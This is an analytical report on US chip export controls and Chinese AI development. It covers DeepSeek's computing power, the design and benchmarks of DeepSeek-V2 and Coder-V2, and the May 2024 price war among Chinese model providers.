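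American writers have also cited the interview for a claim it does not support. CSIS cites Liang as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same result, and presents this as the penalty for using an H800 instead of an H100. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang attributes a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data, for a combined factor of four. On his account, neither factor comes from the chip, so a Chinese company with as many H100s as an American one would still have been at a disadvantage, and better research could remove it.

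Others in China also planned around a shortage of computing power. *The Development of AI Chips Should Not Rely Solely on Advanced Processes* (Sun 2024) quotes Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei's cloud business, as saying that China had to develop AI on the assumption that its computing power was limited. Huawei sells an alternative to Nvidia, so it had a commercial interest in saying so. In January 2025, after R1 came out, dozens of Chinese researchers and investors met in private and concluded that no company had enough computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*. The main dissenter was Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chips.

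### Delay, leaks or efficiency

People who agreed on most of these facts drew three different conclusions from them.

CSIS argued that the controls were working, but with a delay. Until October 2023 China could legally buy chips close to the best in the world, and CSIS attributed the Chinese models of 2024 to this mistake in the first rule. It expected the effect of the controls to grow as American companies moved to newer chips in larger numbers while SMIC failed to advance. CSIS also pointed out that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it didn't sell to China went to another buyer, usually an American company. But CSIS thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, however strict the controls.

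This argument is hard to refute, because weak Chinese models can be taken as a sign that the controls have worked and strong ones as a sign that they have yet to take effect. CSIS goes further and calls it entirely possible that China would have been ahead by 2025 without the controls. It cites as evidence that Chinese companies were already producing more AI patents than American ones and spending nearly as much on data centers. That shows China would have been closer, but Liang's factor of four suggests that it had to catch up on more than hardware.

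The second view was that the controls were leaking too badly to have much effect. The smuggling networks, TSMC's 2 million dies and the way SMIC got its equipment all support this. According to CSIS's sources, two smaller Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American tools legally by promising to make only less advanced chips. In late 2024 they negotiated a sale of the tools to SMIC, which expected to use them to expand its most advanced production from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. CSIS accepts all of this and concludes that the government should enforce the rules better.

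The third conclusion was that the controls had backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". CSIS replied that every AI company wants to save compute and that DeepSeek's savings were in line with the trend, citing an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls made Chinese laboratories unusually efficient, but a weaker one to the claim that they affected what the laboratories worked on, since DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow connections look like a response to the H800.

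Telling these readings apart would require several years of data on how much compute Chinese and American laboratories use and how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

| Chinese compute relative to American | Lag | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Falls behind | Grows | The controls work, with a delay |
| Keeps pace | Stays the same | The controls leak |
| Falls behind | Stays the same | Chinese laboratories make up for it with efficiency, or by learning from American models |

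The price of banned chips inside China would also help in estimating the controls' effect. If an H100 costs much more in Shenzhen than in California, the controls are making chips scarce, regardless of how much smuggling there is. Neither data series existed in usable form at the end of 2024.

### How the estimates held up

Chip smuggling did occur, and it persisted. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. His statement is more credible because it was against his interest,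 but it does not show how many chips reached China in 2024.

Chinese developers could also still rent American chips. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that they were using such chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Bureau had asked for comments on the subject more than three years earlier.

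Fears about Huawei's output look exaggerated so far. In March 2025, CSIS wrote that China would probably have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes 800,000 for 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 2 million for 2026, but calculates that Huawei would still produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Epoch AI also arrives at less than 4%. It rates Huawei's best chip at about half an H100 and identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main constraint on production. The December 2024 rule restricted that memory, so the rule seems to have had an effect once the stockpile was no longer enough. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, still relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

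Minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, leaked in July 2026, cast doubt on SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that the minutes put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 in the spring of 2026, well short of the 24,500 that SemiAnalysis's figures implied for early 2025. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a Bloomberg report that the leak frustrated Liang and that DeepSeek paused its fundraising afterward, which suggests that the meeting, at least, was real. Even if the minutes are accurate, Liang might have left out chips that he could not legally own or that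 belonged to High-Flyer.

In the minutes, Liang kept to his 2024 view and extended it, attributing all of the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. Money had become a problem too. DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), but he said that even if the company spent all of it on compute, it could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

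The minutes also include rough figures for the table's two measurements. DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. That lag is similar to the 9 to 14 months from December 2023 to May 2024, and the US government measured a shorter one, about 8 months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. These figures fit the table's third row, in which the compute gap is very large but the lag has not grown much. The controls probably did restrict Chinese computing power, and Chinese laboratories found ways to make up for most of the shortfall.

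Ordinary progress partly explains how Chinese companies matched American models with less compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that matches a model 12 to 18 months late needs between a third and a fifth of the original compute. DeepSeek's figure of a twentieth leaves a further factor of four to seven to explain. Possible explanations include better engineering than its American rivals' and distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Liang may also have been comparing the companies' total computing power rather than the compute used to train particular models, in which case there may be much less to explain.

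## DeepSeek-V2 and what it showed in May 2024

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, in May 2024, within a day of Eric Schmidt's estimate that the United States was two or three years ahead. It was about as capable as Meta's Llama 3 70B, the best American open-weight model at the time, and less capable than GPT-4. Engineers abroad noticed it mainly for its design, which had two new features and made it unusually cheap to train and run.

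### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund, which uses computer models to pick its trades. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded High-Flyer in 2015. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan (some $15 billion), according to Yu's interview with Liang, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). It had spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 graphics chips, and then spent 1 billion yuan on a second, which held its 10,000 or so A100s.

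Liang told Yu that investing alone would have needed only a few chips, and that he had bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) also describes the purchases as a side project. In May 2023 High-Flyer named a separate company, DeepSeek, to work toward AGI. Liang planned to reproduce GPT-4 while studying how it worked. He expected this to cost more than copying alone, because reproducing a published design takes a few training runs, while research takes many experiments. Venture capitalists wanted products sooner than he did, so he relied on High-Flyer's money and chips.

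DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of November 2023 had mostly followed the design of Llama. V2 was a departure from it.

### Mixture of experts

V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token. Like most language models, it is a stack of layers. In each of its 60 layers, attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of every feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces each network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

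Zhou (2026), in *DeepSeek-V2*, a review of DeepSeek's paper, gives the dimensions. In every layer but the first, V2 has two shared experts, which process every token, and 160 others, from which it selects six per token:

1. The token arrives as a list of 5,120 numbers. Each of the 160 experts has its own list of the same length. The layer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.
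2. The layer converts the 160 sums into scores that add up to one.
3. The six experts with the highest scores process the token, and so do the two shared ones.
4. The layer adds up the results, weighting each of the six by its score.

Each expert has three tables of 5,120 by 1,536 numbers, or about 24 million parameters. With 162 experts in each of 59 layers, the experts make up about 225 billion of V2's 236 billion parameters. Each token passes through only eight experts per layer, or about 11 billion parameters across the 59 layers. Attention and the other parts add about 10 billion more active parameters.

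Most earlier designs had fewer, larger experts and sent each token to one or two of them. Smaller experts allow many more combinations for the same amount of arithmetic. Choosing six experts out of 160, as DeepSeek-V2 does, gives about 21 billion combinations, while choosing three out of 80 experts twice the size would give 82,160. The shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that almost every token needs, so that the others don't each have to learn it (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*).

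During training, the model can send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. DeepSeek countered this with a penalty that training tries to keep low. The penalty is the sum, over all experts, of each expert's share of tokens multiplied by its average score. Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that this widely used method has a flaw. If all the average scores are equal, the penalty is the same no matter how uneven the shares are.

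The experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most three devices, which made sense because H800s have slower connections.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism to save memory. A standard attention layer has many heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head compares its query with the key of every earlier token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the result.

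The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the program computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the memory the cache uses grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Eventually memory, rather than the chip's speed, limits how many people the chip can serve.

V2 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head's key and value have 128 numbers each. A standard design would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Each layer of V2 instead compresses the token into one list of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads. It stores that list plus 64 numbers that record the token's position, for a total of 576.

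| Design | Numbers stored per token, per layer | Layers | Numbers stored per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention with V2's dimensions | 32,768 | 60 | 1,966,080 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 2,048 | 95 | 194,560 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 576 | 60 | 34,560 |

V2 accepts texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text that long would take up about 500 gigabytes with standard attention, but takes up about 9 gigabytes with V2's method, small enough to fit on one of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte chips.

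Rebuilding every old key for each new token would waste time, but the layer can avoid it. If c is the stored list, U the table of numbers that turns it into a key, and q the new token's query, then

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

so the layer can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored lists. The usual way of marking position gets in the way of this. It rotates each key by an angle that depends on where the token stands in the text, and the rotation would come between q and U and differ for every token. DeepSeek therefore left the compressed part unrotated and put the position into a separate 64-number key, which all the heads share.

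DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its own 67B model. The saving is 98% against standard attention, but DeepSeek 67B already used a memory-saving scheme in which 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values. V2 stores 82% fewer numbers than that model. The rest of the saving probably comes from lower precision, since the total comes to 93.3% if the older model stores each number in 16 bits and V2 uses about 6.

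It is less clear whether the compression reduces quality. DeepSeek reported that latent attention outperformed standard attention, which surprised Wang and Kantarcioglu because compressed keys and values can hold less information. They suspected that the separate position key was responsible, and noted that DeepSeek had not published a test of that key alone.

The independent experiments in *On MLA* included such a test, on models with about 35 million parameters. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 94.3 with standard attention and 96.7 with latent attention, so latent attention came close to the standard kind without beating it. Standard attention with a separate position key did worse than either, at 98.8, which counts against Wang and Kantarcioglu's explanation. An older method that has all the heads share one set of keys and values scored 102.2. These models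 were thousands of times smaller than V2, so the result may not carry over, but DeepSeek itself later made a weaker claim, describing the quality as comparable to that of standard attention in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

According to *On MLA*, the code that DeepSeek released with V2 stored the full keys and values, so people had to write additional software to get the memory saving. DeepSeek used the method again in its next model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that this model needed 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

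### A twentieth of GPT-4's compute

For a mixture of experts, the usual rule of thumb for training compute counts only the active parameters, because the others do no work on a given token. DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI gives the same figure. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, is about 20 times as large. At the 40% of rated speed assumed earlier for a well-run cluster, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have done the computation for V2 in about ten days. Mixture-of-experts models usually run less efficiently, but even at a third of that speed the run would have taken a month. Export controls on chips were therefore no obstacle to a single training run of this size.

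DeepSeek-V2 used about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, but it was a weaker model, scoring 78.5% on the MMLU exam against GPT-4's 86.4%. It was also much newer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and if better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, matching GPT-4 in May 2024 would have taken about a seventh of the original amount. V2's lower ability and DeepSeek's own improvements explain the remaining factor of about three. The GPT-4 figure is rough, because Epoch AI inferred it from the hardware and the length of training.

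Epoch AI's check of its own methods gives better evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency. When a company doesn't disclose enough to calculate a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. To test this method, it estimated V2's compute as if the answer were unknown. The result was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, 4.6 times the actual figure, so V2 scored like a typical model trained with that much more compute. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as five, so part of the gap could be error. A model would also look efficient if its training had raised its test scores more than its general ability.

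All these figures leave out the cost of the work leading up to the final training run. SemiAnalysis raised this objection to a widely quoted cost for DeepSeek's next model, citing latent attention as an idea that takes a lot of testing. The objection applies to OpenAI as well, so it doesn't clearly change the ratio. The figures also don't show how much memory the model needs. All 236 billion parameters have to be in memory even though each token uses only 21 billion. At two bytes each, they fill six 80-gigabyte chips, while Llama 3 70B fits on two.

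DeepSeek also reported that V2 was 42.5% cheaper to train than its 67B model. This must be the cost per token, because V2 trained on four times as many tokens and used about a quarter more compute in total. Compute per token fell by 69%, considerably more than cost did, and moving tokens between chips presumably accounts for some of the difference.

### Where V2 won and lost

DeepSeek's own results, as given in Zhou's review, show a large improvement over the 67B model. The scores are for the base models, before any training for conversation.

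| Test | DeepSeek 67B | DeepSeek-V2 | V2 compared with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.3 | 78.5 | Slightly behind |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 68.7 | 78.9 | Behind |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 63.4 | 79.2 | Behind |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 18.7 | 43.6 | Slightly ahead |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 45.1 | 48.8 | Slightly ahead |

The largest gain was in competition mathematics, where the score more than doubled. It's hard to say how much of this came from the new design, because DeepSeek also changed the training text and published little about that text.

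V2's results against Llama 3 70B were mixed. Its lead on MATH was only 43.6 to 42.2, according to Clark (2024) in *Import AI 372*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. V2 also did better on a Chinese version of MMLU, as one would expect, since its training text contained slightly more Chinese than English. Clark also counted V2 as a competitor of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. In the SemiAnalysis article *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, Patel and Nishball (2024) called V2 better than Llama 3 70B and listed GSM8K among its wins, but Llama's base model scored higher than V2's on that test. A tie is a fairer description, and Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* gives the two models the same overall score.

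Meta had released Llama 3 70B less than three weeks before V2, so the Chinese lag in open-weight models was a matter of weeks. V2 did not shorten the lag behind closed models, because it had not caught up with GPT-4.

### DeepSeek-Coder-V2

In June 2024 DeepSeek released a version of V2 for programming and mathematics. According to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the company took a copy of V2 from partway through training, after 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 6 trillion, of which 60% were code and 10% mathematics. Later, it had the model attempt about 40,000 coding and mathematics problems and trained it toward the answers that a separate scoring model rated highly.

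The paper's subtitle describes the model as breaking "the barrier of closed-source models", but the paper's results are more mixed. This table compares the model with OpenAI's April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Test | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Aider (edits to existing files) | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.7% | 73.4% |
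| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 4 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming contests) | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Defects4J (repairing bugs) | 21.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-bench (problems in real software projects) | 12.7% | 18.3% |

The model leads by only one problem on AIME and about three programs out of 164 on HumanEval. Its loss on LiveCodeBench is also small, but that test deserves more weight because its problems date from after DeepSeek collected its code, so they could not have been in the training data. The largest relative gap is on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a reported fault in a large body of existing code. Zhu and colleagues admitted to a "significant gap" in following instructions and blamed it for the poor result. Even there, the model did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored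 11.7%.

The lag depends heavily on the test. Among the models in the paper, the first American one to beat DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on MATH was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. On SWE-bench, a GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 had already scored 22.7%, so the lag there was at least seven months.

If Raimondo, Tsai and Schmidt meant that China would need two years to match GPT-4, their estimates were already wrong for mathematics and short programs, where a Chinese model had passed a newer version of GPT-4 only 15 months after the original came out. The estimates still held for general knowledge, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 79.2% on MMLU, seven points below the original GPT-4. Its extra training had also made it worse than V2 at recalling facts. It scored 82.3% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 86.7% for V2.

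### Reactions abroad

Patel and Nishball wrote about V2 the day after its release. They said the results showed that "Chinese companies are now competitive as well", and that DeepSeek "did not copy what Western firms did". They thought DeepSeek's paper was probably the best of the year for how much it disclosed. Their article was about threats to OpenAI's business, and V2's low price struck them as much as its ability. Their comparison with Llama 3 supports the claim of competitiveness for open-weight models, but one laboratory's model is weak evidence about Chinese companies in general.

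Clark called V2 "a really good model" a week later. He expected Chinese AI models to become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones, and took the paper as a sign that China had many talented teams despite the limits on its computing power. Neither he nor Patel and Nishball said how far behind those teams were. Clark also joked that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards" who understood CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming system. The Chinese interview with Liang that ChinaTalk later translated repeated the phrase as "unfathomable geniuses" and left out CUDA. The same article reports that Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had used V2's training setup for his own models.

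DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also reached a general audience. The American outlet Blaze News presented the release as part of a "tense AI race" in its article *China's DeepSeek Coder*. The article's headline included DeepSeek's claim to have overtaken GPT-4 Turbo but left out the tests on which GPT-4 Turbo was still ahead.

Liang played down the achievement, saying in the interview that V2's ideas would be "quite ordinary" in the United States and that they surprised Americans because they came from a Chinese company. He thought the often-mentioned gap of one or two years mattered less than the difference between originality and imitation. Zhao Hejuan had similarly doubted in May that China could do much without OpenAI's example to follow. Latent attention is a small counterexample, since DeepSeek had no American version to copy, although the rest of V2 built on published American research.

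Zhao had also pointed to China's shortage of top researchers. Liang said nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad, and that most were recent graduates or doctoral students. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

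## The Chinese price war of May 2024

In China, DeepSeek-V2's price drew more attention than its design. Within 16 days of its release on 6 May 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and several smaller companies had cut their own prices, in some cases to zero. Developers pay these prices to use a model running on a company's computers. Companies charge by the token, often more for output (the model's reply) than for input (the text sent to it).

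### From 6 to 22 May

DeepSeek's *Pricing* lists V2 at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, or $0.14 and $0.28. Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million tokens for Ernie 4.0, its best model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Zhipu responded on 11 May by cutting the price of GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1.

On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched its Doubao models for businesses and priced the main one, Doubao Pro, at 0.8 yuan for input. According to Lv's *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (2024), the company claimed that this was 99.3% below the industry average. The "average" seems to have been the price of the most expensive models, since 0.8 yuan is 99.3% less than 120 yuan. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) gives the same percentage but compares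 Doubao Pro with a single Alibaba model that cost 120 yuan.

Alibaba cut the prices of nine Qwen models on 21 May (Le, *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*). The largest cut was to Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, whose input price fell from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Four hours later, Baidu made its Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite models free. Tencent and the voice technology company iFlytek followed on 22 May. *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) lists their cuts by model.

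| Date | Model | New input price (yuan per million tokens) | The company's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 | The same |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 1 | GLM-4, still 100 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | 0.8 | The same |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 0.5 | Qwen-Max, 40 for input and 120 for output |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Lite | Free | Ernie 4.0, 120 before the cuts |
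| 22 May | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite | Free | Hunyuan-Pro, input price cut by 70% |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark Lite | Free | Spark3.5 Max, 21 |

Only DeepSeek and ByteDance sold their best models at the new low prices. The Qwen-Max prices are for the April 2024 version and come from a later Alibaba Cloud list. Tencent's cut to Hunyuan-Pro left the output price unchanged, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent latest Chinese tech giant enter LLM price war*. *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析* (Wang and Wang, 2024), an analysis of the price war from the Chinese think tank CCID, observed that the free models were mainly lightweight and that companies had not lowered their charges for customizing or installing models.

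Sources disagree about when the price of Zhipu's GLM-4 reached 100 yuan per million tokens. TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024) says that the company cut the price by more than half, to 100 yuan, in early June, but Wang and Wang give 100 yuan as the price Zhipu left unchanged in May. Either way, GLM-4 cost at least 50 times as much as DeepSeek-V2. 01.AI refused to take part and kept its new Yi-Large model at 20 yuan. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that everyone loses in a price war.

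### The cost of one job

Suppose that in May 2024 a company wanted summaries of 10,000 English reports, each 3,500 words long. Wang and Wang count about 700,000 English words to a million tokens, so each report is 5,000 tokens and the set is 50 million. Summaries of 200 tokens each add 2 million tokens of output. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2024, *13th May 2024*).

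| Model | Input, 50 million tokens | Output, 2 million tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Long | $3.50 | about $0.60 | about $4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | $7.00 | $0.56 | $7.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | $39.00 | $1.90 | $40.90 |
| GPT-4o | $250.00 | $30.00 | $280.00 |

Qwen-Long's output price is a later figure from modelcompare.dev, but output is so small a part of this job that a different price would hardly matter. The Llama prices are averages across the cloud companies that offered the model, taken from *Prices Tumble*, an American newsletter article from late 2024.

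GPT-4o cost 37 times as much as DeepSeek-V2 for this job, but it was also a better model. Llama 3 70B is a fairer comparison because it was about as capable as V2, and it cost 5.4 times as much as V2. GPT-4o cost about seven times as much as Llama, and both are American models, so the larger part of the gap between OpenAI's price and DeepSeek's had nothing to do with China.

Alibaba's own comparison was more flattering. Chen (2024), in *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest*, repeats the company's figure that Qwen-Long cost one four-hundredth as much as GPT-4, which implies a GPT-4 price of about $28 per million input tokens. GPT-4o had been available for a week at $5, and Qwen-Long cost about one-seventieth as much as that.

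Prices per token are also hard to compare for Chinese text, because each model divides text into tokens differently. Wang and Wang estimate that a million tokens hold about 500,000 Chinese characters, while Wallstreetcn's examples for Doubao and Qwen work out to 1.6 million characters. A model that fits three times as many characters into a token costs a third as much per character at the same list price.

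### Cheaper computation

Companies could charge less partly because models had become cheaper to run. V2's design let one server handle many users at once. DeepSeek claimed that a server with eight H800 chips could produce more than 50,000 output tokens per second at its peak. Patel and Nishball estimated that such a server could earn $50.40 an hour by selling 180 million tokens. Renting the server in China cost about $15 an hour, leaving $35.40, a gross margin of 70%.

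This is an upper limit, since no server is busy every second and the speed is DeepSeek's own figure. KrASIA's "over 70%" is the same estimate, since its article repeated the $35.40. Still, the calculation leaves a lot of room for error, because on the same assumptions the server would cover its cost at 30% of peak output, even with no revenue from input. The estimate covers only the cost of running the model, not salaries, research or training.

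Liang Wenfeng gave a more modest account in his July interview. He said DeepSeek had worked out its costs and added a small margin, on the principle that "we don't subsidize nor make exorbitant profits", in ChinaTalk's translation. One would expect a small margin from a server that is busy part of the time. At 40% of peak, for example, the margin on output would be about 26%. Liang said he hadn't been trying to take customers from anyone and that the reaction had surprised him. He said he had cut the price because research on new designs had lowered his costs, and because he thought AI should be affordable.

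The other companies' costs had fallen too. Baidu said that running its Ernie models cost 1% of what it once had. If so, part of the old price was profit margin, and even a very large cut didn't necessarily mean selling at a loss. But Alibaba's costs can't have dropped by 97% between 6 and 21 May. Cheaper computation made the price cuts possible, but it doesn't explain why so many companies made them in the same two weeks.

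### Cloud customers

The large companies in the price war also rented out computers and storage, and cheap models could attract customers to those services. Baidu's platform let customers use the lighter models for free but charged for adapting, evaluating and deploying them. KrASIA called the models a "storefront" for cloud services. Fu Sheng, the head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, told Zheng much the same and added that start-ups had no cloud business that could benefit from the price cuts.

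Cloud companies needed new business. Alibaba's quarterly cloud revenue had grown only 3% in a year, to 25.6 billion yuan, and the company had promised investors a return to double-digit growth. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reports that growth in the business cloud market slowed from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second, while state telecom companies gained market share. A price war over ordinary cloud services had already been going on for months, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024).

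A subsidy would also have been cheap. Xiao's *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing* reports that Doubao models were processing over 4 trillion tokens a day by late 2024, 33 times as many as at launch, which implies around 120 billion a day at launch. If customers had paid the input price of 0.8 yuan per million for all of those tokens, they would have brought in about 100,000 yuan a day ($14,000). Alibaba Cloud was taking in about 280 million yuan a day. Companies of this size could give models away with little effect on their revenue, at least until usage grew.

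Liang believed that his larger rivals were selling at a loss, because he thought their costs were much higher than his. This was a guess, and it made DeepSeek look good. He said he had never expected any of them to take a loss to match his price. He dismissed Zhipu's cut because it applied only to an entry-level product, and named ByteDance as the first to follow him with a flagship model.

### Similar products and few users

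With more than 200 language models on the market, customers in China had little reason to prefer one over another. Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Zheng that the models' abilities had converged, so when one company cut its prices, the others had to follow. The timing fits his explanation well. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by Disruption Banking, thought Alibaba was probably responding to Doubao, and Baidu responded to Alibaba four hours later. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) points out that Chinese companies have also fought price wars over electric cars and online shopping.

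The evidence for weak demand is more mixed. Chen cites a count of 73.8 million users of generative AI in China in March 2024, only 6% of people who used the internet on their phones. But the number of users was nine times what it had been a year before. Demand from businesses was weaker. Generative AI and related services made up 6.9% of Baidu's cloud revenue in the first quarter, or about 320 million yuan.

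Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud unit, argued that price was the obstacle to businesses using AI. He said that nine out of ten experimental projects fail, and that the cost of trying one had dropped from 800,000 yuan to 8,000. The research company Gartner's *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) predicted that the cuts would have a very limited effect on businesses in the short term, because most were still at an early stage with AI and had few ways to deploy it. Doubao's usage grew, but the total doesn't separate paying businesses from ByteDance's own apps, so the growth doesn't show that Tan was right.

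Competition between similar products seems to best explain why the cuts came so quickly, and promoting cloud services seems to best explain why they were so deep. Neither explains why DeepSeek moved first, since it had no cloud business to promote and, by Liang's account, wasn't looking for customers.

### What a low price proves

A low price is evidence of good engineering when tests show that the model is capable and the company can keep selling it at that price without losing money. The price alone isn't evidence of capability, since anyone can sell a bad model cheaply. If the company is covering a loss from other income, the price reflects only how much it's willing to spend. Efficient engineering matters more in a country short of chips, because a model that needs half as many lets a company serve twice as many people.

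DeepSeek is the clearest case of low prices made possible by efficiency. Because V2 was an open-weight model with a published design, outsiders could test its ability and check much of the reasoning about its cost. High-Flyer could have paid for a subsidy, but the estimate from Patel and Nishball suggests it didn't need to. They also wrote that the start-ups hosting Meta's and Mistral's models were losing money, which means DeepSeek was undercutting prices that were already unprofitable.

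Later figures point the same way but don't settle the matter. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's own February 2025 calculation of a theoretical 545% profit margin on R1, a later model. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek still charged $0.28 per million output tokens for its V4-Flash model, the same as V2 at launch. In August it raised the price to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). The increase doesn't show that the old price was below cost, because a company with too few chips has good reason to charge more when demand is highest.

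It is less clear whether ByteDance was selling at a loss. Xiao's unnamed sources said that Doubao still made a gross profit after the cuts, and that its successor, released in January 2025 at the same input price of 0.8 yuan, had a gross margin of 50%. If they were right, Liang was wrong about at least one of his rivals. The sources had an obvious interest in saying so, but keeping a loss-making price for eight months would have become increasingly expensive as usage grew 33-fold. ByteDance's model business as a whole did lose money, because of its research spending. Doubao was a closed model, so outsiders could not check its running costs as they could V2's.

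Alibaba called Qwen-Long equal to GPT-4 and had strong reasons to sell it below cost, but there is no good public evidence on whether it did. Its price therefore doesn't show whether the model was efficient or subsidized. The free models from Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek are even weaker evidence, because they were light versions that cost little to run and the companies gave them away to attract customers. Baidu and iFlytek still charged for their best models, so the free ones did not show that Chinese companies had caught up with OpenAI.

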